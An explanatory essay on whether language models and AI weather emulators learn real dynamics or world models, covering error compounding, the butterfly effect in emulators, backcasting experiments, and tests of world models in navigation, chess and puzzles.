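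No one could build such a model by counting, for the same reason that Lorenz found no good analogs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of only ten tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but a user's prompt of several hundred words will still rarely have occurred word for word in the training text. Kambhampati accordingly says that language models reconstruct a likely completion word by word, which he calls approximate retrieval, rather than looking up exact passages as a database does.

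"Approximate retrieval" could mean changing the names in a remembered passage, which would be close to analog forecasting. It could also mean applying a rule learned from thousands of passages, though "retrieval" would then be a misleading word. Kambhampati's group tried to separate the two by giving GPT-4 planning problems with the names of objects and actions disguised. This left the logic intact but made the wording unfamiliar, so retrieval would be less effective. GPT-4 did much worse on the disguised problems, while renaming does not affect ordinary planning programs. The result is good evidence that GPT-4's plans depended heavily on familiar wording, but weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. The test also could not show that approximate retrieval is all a language model can ever do.

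### Many shortcuts instead of one method

Researchers can sometimes look inside a network and find out which method it uses. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced how language models answer simple arithmetic problems, and found that they rely on what the paper calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than a store of remembered sums or the procedure that children learn at school. Individual neurons respond to simple properties of a problem, such as the range its result falls in, and raise the scores of answers that have the property. Together, these neurons account for most of the models' accuracy. One of them, neuron 3168 in layer 30, most strongly raises the scores of the answers "5", "005" and "05". The paper classifies it under two heuristics, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results with the digit pattern 005.

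Rough rules can combine to give exact answers. When a network adds 47 and 85, some neurons might favour every number from 127 to 136, based on a rough estimate, while others favour numbers that end in 2, because 7 and 5 make 12. Only 132 fits both. Neither group has added the numbers, and the network need not have seen this sum before, because a hundred combinations of last digits, together with a rough estimate of size, cover a great many sums.

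The Othello network described earlier could keep track of its board in a similar way. Anywhere on the board, a newly placed disc flips any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. A network might learn this rule once and apply it everywhere, or it might learn about 300 separate rules, one for each square and direction in which a flip can start. Both networks could play legal moves almost all the time, but the second could be reliable in the middle of the board and poor in some corner that rarely matters in the training games. A researcher who found such uneven errors would have reason to suspect a bag of heuristics.

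A bag of heuristics differs from retrieval because it gives correct answers to problems that were not in the training data. But its successes don't show that the network has a single general method. An emulator could also have separate rules for the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean where a physicist would use one rule for both.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Even approximate retrieval can produce a solution only if that solution, or something close to it, already exists somewhere. In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed.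 Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The invariant subspace problem is a particularly good test of the retrieval account because there is a record of what Claude had read. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every linear operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, similarly, every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, maps some closed subspace other than the zero point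 and the whole space into itself.

The answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces is no. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator without any such subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the history. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, but these did not settle the Hilbert case. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, then withdrew it when a gap emerged. Enflo posted another argument for yes in 2023, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) lists a second from that year, by Charles Neville. A system that repeated the published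 attempts to settle the problem would have given the wrong answer. Go Check Yourself also ran the computer-readable version of Claude's proof through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it, and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces.

Claude borrowed from an earlier result, in a way that looks much like what a human specialist does with a promising new paper. On November 5, while working on the problem, it read a construction from an OpenAI result published the month before. That result was about hyperinvariant subspaces, which the given operator and every operator that commutes with it map into themselves. An operator without hyperinvariant subspaces is easier to find than one without any invariant subspaces, because it may still have ordinary invariant ones. Both constructions assemble an operator from blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute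 with the operator, but the range of any such projection is an invariant subspace, so Claude could not simply reuse the construction. It instead linked copies of the same block through small perturbations, and had its proof on November 14.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995, so a defender of the retrieval account could describe Claude's work as a very long translation. That description would not fit the invariant subspace problem.

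Another objection is that the model only produces variations on familiar arguments, and the proof checker finds the proof by discarding the bad ones. But if a proof needs 30 correct choices and a model makes each with probability 0.1, a complete attempt succeeds on average once in $10^{30}$ tries. Checking each step helps only partly, because a checker can confirm that a step follows from the previous ones but not that it leads toward the goal. The model must therefore choose useful steps far more often than chance would, in a problem where nobody had written down which steps were useful.

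These proofs are poor evidence that language models represent the physical world. A mathematical problem is fully stated in its text, but a story about a kitchen leaves out most details of the kitchen. Proof checkers also give a model feedback as it works, and such feedback is seldom available for claims about people or places.

The networks may still plausibly retrieve parts of remembered cases. A language model may get its techniques and turns of phrase from training text, and an emulator may get its local weather patterns from ERA5, and each may combine them into something new. This is compatible with original proofs and accurate forecasts of unprecedented weather, so it does not imply that the networks merely repeat their data. It does give a reason to expect uneven performance. A network that has learned many partial rules can be excellent where they overlap but fail on a case that looks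 no harder, because it never learned one of the rules it needs there or because one of them depends on a coincidence in the training data.

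## Do growing errors show that a model lacks the dynamics?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that writing one token at a time dooms a language model's long answers. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the argument from slides that LeCun showed in September 2025. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

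$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, an answer of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, is correct with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about one in 23,000. LeCun accepts that training can make $e$ smaller. But with any fixed value above zero, the probability still approaches zero as the answer gets longer, and in the slides he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

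The main complaint about error growth in weather emulators is that small errors grow too slowly, even though emulators should also be prone to compounding errors, since each step of a rollout inherits the errors of the one before.

### What the formula leaves out

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra but notes that the argument assumes that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from an error.

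It matters a great deal whether errors are independent. Suppose a model gets 1 percent of its tokens wrong on average, but only because it misreads one question in a hundred and then gets every token of that answer wrong. It still answers 99 percent of questions perfectly, however long the answers are. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might instead correct itself.

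Miranda's alternative formula allows for that. An answer is either on track or off track, and one that has gone off track returns with some probability $r$ at each token. The probability of being on track after $n$ tokens is then

$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}(1-r-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.01 and $r$ is 0.1, this comes to about 0.91 after 100 tokens and is still about 0.91 after 1,000. LeCun's formula gives the probability that every token is right, while this one gives the probability that the answer is right at the end, even if there were errors along the way. LeCun's is the better measure for a telephone number, but this one is closer to what the user cares about in a long calculation where the model spots a slip and corrects it six lines later. A comment on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* also points out that text can move away from the distribution of the training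 data and still be coherent and true.

To recover from errors, a model needs some way to detect them, such as a proof checker. Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. If each line had ten tokens, LeCun's formula would require fewer than about five errors per billion tokens for a 50 percent chance of success. Claude didn't need to be that accurate, because it could rewrite whatever the checker rejected.

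METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, provides evidence on other long tasks. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026 and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

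Models fail more often on longer tasks, as LeCun would expect. If the chance of failure were the same for every hour of work, a model that completes half of its one-hour tasks would have an hourly failure rate of 50 percent, and a model that completes half of its 27-hour tasks would have a rate of only 2.5 percent. Success may still fall exponentially with task length, but the hourly failure rate has dropped quickly. An hour of work can also include many mistakes that the model made and then fixed.

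These horizons are for tasks with checkable answers, where mistakes are easiest to notice. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. The task lengths are also partly guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the measure.

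Whatever these numbers turn out to be, they are weak evidence about whether a model has a world model. A clerk who understands addition perfectly will still produce errors that follow LeCun's formula exactly if he miscopies one digit in a hundred, and a program can recite a memorised proof of any length without making an error or understanding the proof.

### Why a perfect weather model would also go wrong

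Weather forecasters know that growing errors do not necessarily mean a model is bad. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states soon lead to different weather. Errors as large as those in today's forecasts double about once a day. At that rate, an error of one centimetre per second in the wind grows to about ten metres per second in ten days, even if every equation is right.

In 1969 Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show that very small errors grow much faster than large ones, so each further improvement in measuring the present extends the forecast by less. If errors of every size doubled daily, each halving of the initial error would gain forecasters another day, and they could see as far ahead as they liked by measuring more accurately. Suppose instead that an error needs four days to spread from large storms to the whole planet, two days to reach large storms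 from smaller features, one day to reach those from still smaller ones, and so on. The total is $4 + 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \ldots$, which never exceeds eight days, however small the scale at which the error begins. These numbers are invented, but the real limit arises in a similar way and is about two weeks.

Meteorologists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this rapid growth from small scales to large ones, as distinct from ordinary chaos. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages. First, a tiny disturbance changes where and when clouds form, and within 6 to 12 hours two forecasts that differ only in that disturbance have unrelated clouds. Next, air flowing out of the storms and waves in the surrounding air carry the differences outward, and the larger winds and pressures adjust to them. Finally, the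 differences grow into the large weather systems. Operational forecasts skip the first two stages because their starting errors are already large. The butterfly effect dominates only once those errors shrink to about a tenth of their present size.

### Small errors that grow too slowly

Selz and Craig tested whether AI models reproduce this. In a pilot study in 2023 they had found that Pangu-Weather does not. For the 2026 study they added five newer models, including GraphCast and GenCast. They gave each model five versions of the weather on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. The versions differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in ECMWF's starting state. Selz and Craig then measured how far apart the five forecasts drifted at the height of the jet stream, using the difference kinetic energy

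$$DKE = \text{var}(u) + \text{var}(v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the west–east and south–north winds and the variance is taken across the five forecasts. For comparison they ran ICON, a German numerical model, with a grid as fine as 2.5 kilometres.

In ICON, the difference kinetic energy grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger emulator, the tiny differences grew from the start at the slow rate that is normal for large errors, or even shrank a little at first. In another set of runs, Selz and Craig varied the size of the initial differences. ICON's predictability levelled off at 12 to 13 days, whereas Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no limit. If the two emulators were right, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

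Rounding errors largely explain why differences grew quickly in GraphCast, which at first seems more realistic because of this growth and because its forecasts levelled off at about 15 days. Networks usually run on graphics processors at reduced precision, and the resulting errors can be larger than the tiny differences being tested. When Selz and Craig ran GraphCast on an ordinary processor, the spread fell by a factor of about five. Two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost their rapid growth completely. The early differences in these models were scattered almost evenly around the globe, whereas in ICON they appeared where it was raining, as the butterfly effect requires.

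NeuralGCM's failure is particularly informative because it happened even though the model has the right equations for large-scale air flow. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves those equations and uses a neural network only for clouds and other processes too small for its grid.

After about two days, the differences grew at a similar rate in every model, including ICON. The emulators therefore reproduce the ordinary chaos of large weather systems and lack only the faster growth of very small errors. This first experiment used a single starting date, but the contrast with ICON is so large that an unusual day is unlikely to explain it.

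The missing butterfly effect probably does little harm to everyday forecasts, which start with errors about a thousand times larger than the ones in this test. Selz and Craig see no sign of harm so far, though they allow for exceptions in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone turns into an ordinary storm outside the tropics. The choice of model matters a great deal to scientists who want to know how far ahead weather is predictable at all, and Selz and Craig trust the numerical models on this question. They also cite a different view, in Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim's 2026 paper "Atmospheric predictability beyond 30 days with machine learning".

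### Variety made from noise

In GenCast and other generative ensembles, members can differ without a small error growing, because each member draws its own random noise. A different concern is whether those differences look like weather.

One test is to split the wind into patterns of different sizes and measure the energy in each, which gives an energy spectrum. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes how Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues did this for a year of GenCast forecasts. The ensemble members drifted apart realistically at the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, but not below about 400 kilometres. In numerical models, the smallest patterns lose energy as a forecast proceeds, but in GenCast they gained energy until the spectrum was as flat as that of white noise, which is equally strong at every scale. The rotating and spreading parts of the wind also became equally strong, as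 they would in pure noise. Kim suspects that the random noise from which GenCast builds its forecasts remains in the result. The team found the same flat spectrum in AIFS-ENS, an AI ensemble from ECMWF.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four generative ensembles with ECMWF's numerical one. Their results support Kim's suspicion. GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which draw their noise independently at every point, were the two that built up extra energy at small scales. FourCastNet 3, whose noise varies smoothly from place to place, did not stand out in this way. In all four ensembles the differences between members spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small differences well. The three models without built-in equations also did not pass energy from small patterns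 to large ones as the numerical ensemble did. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM did, although it had too little energy in medium-sized patterns.

An ensemble can therefore have about the right spread for the wrong reason. This may not matter much to someone who uses the spread of GenCast's tracks to decide whether to evacuate a coast, since the tracks depend mainly on the large scales that GenCast handles well. It matters more to a researcher who wants to learn from GenCast how one storm grows out of another.

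### Predicting yesterday's weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested emulators' dynamics by training one to predict the weather backwards in time. They first trained a network modelled on Pangu-Weather to predict the weather 24 hours later. They then trained an identical network on the same ERA5 data with inputs and outputs exchanged, so that it predicted the weather 24 hours earlier, which they call backcasting. They scored both networks by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal in the pressure pattern about five kilometres up. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and forecasters conventionally count anything above 0.6 as skilful. The forward network was skilful for 9.1 days and the backward network for 6.5 days.

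It is strange that backcasting works at all. A simple example is heat spreading along a metal bar. A ripple of temperature with wavenumber $k$ (narrower ripples have a higher $k$) fades as

$$\hat{T}(k,t) = \hat{T}(k,0)\,e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how well the metal conducts heat. If one ripple fades to a tenth of its height in an hour, a ripple half as wide fades to a ten-thousandth, because $k^2$ is four times as large. Anyone who runs the equation backward has to multiply by 10,000 instead of dividing. The slightest error in the narrow ripple then grows 10,000-fold in an hour, and errors in still narrower ripples grow even faster. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere too, so a numerical model run backward soon produces nonsense.

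ERA5 might have made backcasting artificially easy, because observations continually correct the dataset. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs without observations. Backcasting still worked, although the gap in skill between forecasting and backcasting was wider. None of the networks showed the butterfly effect in either direction.

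They suspected that all of this had one cause, the coarse-graining of the training data. ERA5 contains no individual clouds, leaves out some variables, and usually reaches the network as snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. No one can train an emulator on the complete atmosphere to see what difference that makes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned instead to Lorenz 96, a set of equations that behaves a little like weather and is small enough to record in full. It has eight large, slow variables $X_i$ arranged in a ring. Each is coupled to 32 small, fast variables $Y_{i,j}$. With the constants they chose, each large variable changes as

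$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = X_{i-1}(X_{i+1} - X_{i-2}) - X_i + 20 - \sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j}$$

The first term moves disturbances around the ring, the second damps them, the 20 is a constant push, and the sum represents the effect of the small variables. A similar equation governs each small variable.

The 12 networks shared a design and a squared-error loss. Half predicted forward in time and half backward. Half saw only the large variables, and half saw all the variables. Snapshots were one, five or ten steps apart in the program that solved the equations.

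The networks with the least information behaved like real emulators. They forecast the large variables well, could also predict the past, and had no butterfly effect. In the networks with complete data, small errors grew explosively and predictions of the past diverged, as they do when a computer solves the equations backward. These networks were more faithful to the system, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large.

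Coarse data help because they leave out the small variables. In the full system, errors in those variables grow fast and soon make the large variables inaccurate too. A network trained without the small variables can still learn their average effect on the large ones, and it has no small-scale errors to amplify. In the network trained on the coarsest data, errors in the large variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the full system.

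Hassanzadeh and colleagues then found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, using its four published networks without retraining them. When they ran each network continuously on its own, the 24-hour network's forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the one-hour network's for 2.0 days. But tiny errors in the one-hour network grew rapidly and spread from small scales to larger ones, much as they do in ICON.

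The one-hour network might do badly simply because it takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step adds error. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the fast growth of tiny errors, because the Lorenz 96 networks that saw only the large variables didn't develop it even with the shortest step. Still, the one-hour network's error growth is not entirely physical. It is not always strongest where it rains, and the network can become unstable near the poles. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

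These experiments partly answer the question of whether an emulator learns weather as if it were a video, which plays equally well in both directions. Even with coarse data, the emulators predict the past less well than the future, so they have learned something about the direction of time. The same kind of network on Lorenz 96 lost the ability to predict the past when it was given more complete data. Skilful backcasting is therefore better evidence about what the training data contained than about whether neural networks can learn dynamics.

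### What removes the butterfly effect?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why emulators lack the butterfly effect. The first is the loss function. Training with a squared-error loss pushes forecasts toward the average outcome, which is almost the same for two almost identical starting states. This can't be the main reason, because the Lorenz 96 networks with complete data had the same loss and showed rapid error growth. GenCast, which doesn't predict an average, also lacks the butterfly effect.

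Selz and Craig put more weight on data assimilation. The errors in the training data's atmospheric states are about a thousand times as large as the differences in their experiment. A well-trained network should learn to ignore such small differences because the larger errors obscure them. This is a reasonable explanation of why Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect, but networks trained on PlaSim, whose states contain no such errors, lack it too.

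The remaining explanation is coarse-graining, for which Hassanzadeh and colleagues have the best evidence. In Lorenz 96, they changed only the data, and the effect appeared or disappeared depending on which data they used. Their evidence from the real atmosphere is weaker, because they could vary only the time step and had no finer version of ERA5 to compare. Errors from data assimilation may well also contribute in real emulators, where they are present alongside coarse-graining.

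The two groups disagree more clearly about how to judge the emulators. Selz and Craig consider the high-resolution version of ICON the most accurate representation of reality available. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that most of what scientists know about the butterfly effect comes from numerical models, which have flaws of their own, so an emulator is not wrong just because it differs from one. In *The physics of AI weather models* (2026), Craig, Selz and colleagues suggest that emulators may be solving physical equations of a different kind. They propose that each point of a network's internal mesh acts like a particle moving toward a minimum of a learned energy. They found that GraphCast and Aurora change large patterns in their early layers and smaller ones later, which fits the proposal but does not establish it. Different equations for large-scale weather could be just as valid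 as the usual ones. An unlimited forecast range is harder to defend on those grounds, because real thunderstorms would have to not amplify small disturbances.

Weather modelers have long accepted leaving out some physics on purpose. Many numerical models use equations that exclude sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. Leaving out small, fast motions is harder to justify, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, because they do affect the weather.

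LeCun wants to replace language models with networks that also discard irrelevant detail and predict an abstract summary of what comes next. Emulators are evidence that discarding detail can make predictions much better. But they achieve this while feeding their own output back in step by step, which is the procedure LeCun uses his formula to argue against.

### Rollouts that last for years

Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day three months ahead, but modellers can still run an emulator for months or decades and check whether its climate stays realistic, with the right average temperatures and number of storms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an emulator that was trained on coarse-grained output from a detailed simulation and closely reproduced that simulation's main climate statistics.

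Such a rollout failed long ago by LeCun's standard, because its weather on any given date is wrong. But something must be correcting its errors, or they would build up until the temperatures became impossible. In the real atmosphere, unusually warm air radiates more heat and cools. A stable emulator must have learned some equivalent, at least for the errors it tends to make. This correction corresponds to the recovery probability in Miranda's formula, except that the rollout returns to plausible weather rather than to the weather that actually happened.

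However, a model can be stable without having the dynamics. A program that printed the average weather for each date would never become unstable, and a network that blurs its forecasts a little at every step may be stable for much the same reason. Storms and variability therefore need checking as well as averages. Instability doesn't prove that a model lacks the dynamics either. NeuralGCM's equation solver needs a one-hour step to stay stable, and it would fail with a longer step even though its equations would be the same. A model that produces a realistic present-day climate may also respond wrongly to a change such as more carbon dioxide. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to simple learned models that got such responses wrong when some variables were missing from their data.

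Language models have no equivalent of ICON to be compared with. If a chatbot continues the same story twice, the versions soon diverge because the model picks its tokens at random, and neither version is an error. There is also no independent estimate of how fast they should diverge. Physics provides one for weather, so if an emulator's tiny errors double once a day from the start, it is missing something, however good its forecasts are. Researchers can count how often a language model's long answers are wrong, but this measures reliability, not whether the model has learned how the world changes. A closer equivalent of the weather test would need a subject with known rules. In Othello, for example, a researcher could change one early move and work out exactly how the legal moves should differ 20 turns later.

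## How can a model score well and still break the known rules?

A program can pick a legal move almost every time without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

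A model that identifies the legal moves in every position must have recovered the rules, but one that is nearly always right about the next move may still be far from recovering them, because two different positions can allow the same moves for many turns. If the first column has room for three more discs on one board and for ten on another, the column stays open on both until someone has dropped three discs there. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in computer science, guarantees that for any two truly different states, some sequence of moves is valid from one and not from the other, but that sequence can be long.

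### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare continuations of many steps. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model separates them correctly. One of its scores is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}$$

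where $B$ contains the shortest continuations that are possible from the first state but not the second, and $D_m$ contains the continuations that the model allows after the first sequence but not after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are real. When the two states are the same, no distinction is real, so a pair scores 1 if the model makes none and 0 if it makes any. The random Connect-4 program would get full marks for compression, because it treats all positions alike, and a distinction recall of zero.

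For the main experiment, the researchers took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained networks from scratch on 2.9 million shortest routes, on 31 million routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered, and on 91 million random walks. In the detour test, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

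| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location readable by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Altered shortest | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

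The network trained on shortest routes scores very well in the first two columns, and 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible. Yet it treated two routes to the same place alike only about a tenth of the time. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, its score fell from 99 to 69 percent. Its training sequences average about 40 tokens, so only about a third of routes would have included a detour, and the network must have failed on nearly all of those.

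They also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, using a method that kept to real streets for as long as it could. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the method produced something much closer to Manhattan. But the same network handled detours almost perfectly, so a bizarre reconstructed map doesn't necessarily mean that a network will navigate badly.

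Some of the low scores may be due to the test itself. The shortest routes never include a legal turn away from the destination, so training on them does little to raise the probability a network gives such turns. That could lower its distinction recall even if it had a good map. It doesn't explain the poor compression, because the shortest way onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. But the compression test counts a continuation as allowed only if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1 percent, so a pair of routes to the same corner can fail because one turn gets 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after the other.

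*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the taxi benchmark with deeper networks and removes test cases that require longer planning than the training data did, because planning errors can be mistaken for errors in the map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that the original random-walk network contains a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. If so, that network's errors come from how it uses the map.

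### Forcing a mistake

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the probability threshold by looking for a single clear mistake. They trained 24 networks on records of chess games and had an opponent play White against each one. The opponent always chose the legal move after which the network assigned the highest probability to an illegal reply.

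They also require less than Vafa and colleagues do. A network passes if it never makes an illegal move, even if it would never make some legal ones. This weaker requirement is fairer, because a theoretical result from 1967 shows that no learner can be sure of recovering exactly the valid sequences from examples alone, even for fairly simple rules.

None of the 24 networks passed. The networks with the most training data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary test games. One of these had trained on 10 million random games, and the opponent forced it into an illegal move in 97 percent of 1,000 games. When White instead played the network's own preferred moves, with any illegal ones corrected, it made an illegal move in only 17 percent of games. A network trained on 16 million human games was forced into an illegal move in under 40 percent of games, but the figure rose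 to 86 percent when the games began with 60 random legal moves. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game grew longer than any in their training data, although the rules for moving pieces don't depend on the length of the game.

### From seating puzzles to simulated worlds

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found similar trouble in large chatbots, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state of a puzzle is the set of arrangements still possible after the statements given so far. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, B is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56.

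Later models do better on related tasks, though the measures differ. *FINEREASON* (2025) tests whether models can judge if a partly filled puzzle can still be solved. On Sudoku, GPT-4o was right 52 percent of the time, about what guessing would give, while o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 81 percent. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the best model, GPT-oss-120B, solved 69 percent of the riddles. In seating puzzles, models often placed the first few people correctly and then broke an early condition when they placed a later person.

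*Grid-Bench* (2026) tests much newer models on small grid worlds that change through a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave the complete state correctly 95 percent of the time after one event and 13 percent of the time after 64. That is better than the roughly 4 percent expected after 64 events if each one carried an independent 5 percent risk of error. All six models sometimes got a long history right after getting a shorter part of the same history wrong, so a mistake didn't mean that a model was unable to solve the case.

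*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), another benchmark, has language models write world models as programs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both produced working programs for all 27 open-ended cases, but the programs differed greatly in content. Claude's scored 0.72 for coverage of the situation and 0.45 for precision, while GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 0.21 and 0.77. In one comparison, 10 of Claude's 11 programs involved chance, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11 did. Both kinds passed a validity check, much as all three taxi networks passed the next-turn test.

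### Why the lowest error goes to a blurred storm

Average error can be misleading in weather too, because a squared-error loss favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 metres per second to exactly one of three towns, each equally likely, and leave the other two calm. A forecast that picks one town has an expected squared error of 1,200, added up over the towns. A forecast of 10 metres per second in all three has an error of only 600, although that weather never happens. A storm forecast in the wrong place counts as an error both there and where it struck, which forecasters call the double penalty.

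In general, if $X$ is the uncertain outcome and $c$ the forecast,

$$E[(X-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + (E[X]-c)^2$$

and the error is smallest when $c$ is the average outcome. Absolute error, which Pangu-Weather's developers used, favours the median instead. In the example, the best forecast is then no storm at all, with an expected error of 30 against 40 for either of the others.

A blurred forecast still respects some physical relations. Away from the equator, large-scale winds are close to geostrophic balance, in which the push from high toward low pressure cancels the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation:

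$$v_g = \frac{1}{f}\,\frac{\Delta\Phi}{\Delta x}$$

Here $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in geopotential over a distance $\Delta x$, and $f$ depends on latitude. This relation is linear, so the average of several balanced states is itself balanced. Near the centre of a hurricane, air moves in such tight circles that centrifugal force matters as well, and the relation becomes gradient wind balance:

$$\frac{v^2}{r} + fv = \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial r}$$

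where $r$ is the distance from the centre. The squared term means that averaging can break this balance. Suppose the wind 50 kilometres from the centre will be either 60 or 20 metres per second, and both possible storms are perfectly balanced. The average wind is 40, but at a latitude of 20 degrees the average pressure gradient is about a quarter too steep for it. A network that had learned the dynamics perfectly would therefore fail a test of gradient wind balance if its training rewarded average forecasts.

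### Weak updrafts and noisy pressure

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined how much wind energy Pangu-Weather's forecasts contain at each scale. The forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths below about 500 to 700 kilometres, although the model's grid points are only about 28 kilometres apart. In ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, the energy at each scale stayed nearly the same from 12 hours to five days ahead. In a five-and-a-half-day forecast of Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hectopascals, compared with 957 in the ECMWF forecast and 944 in reality (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

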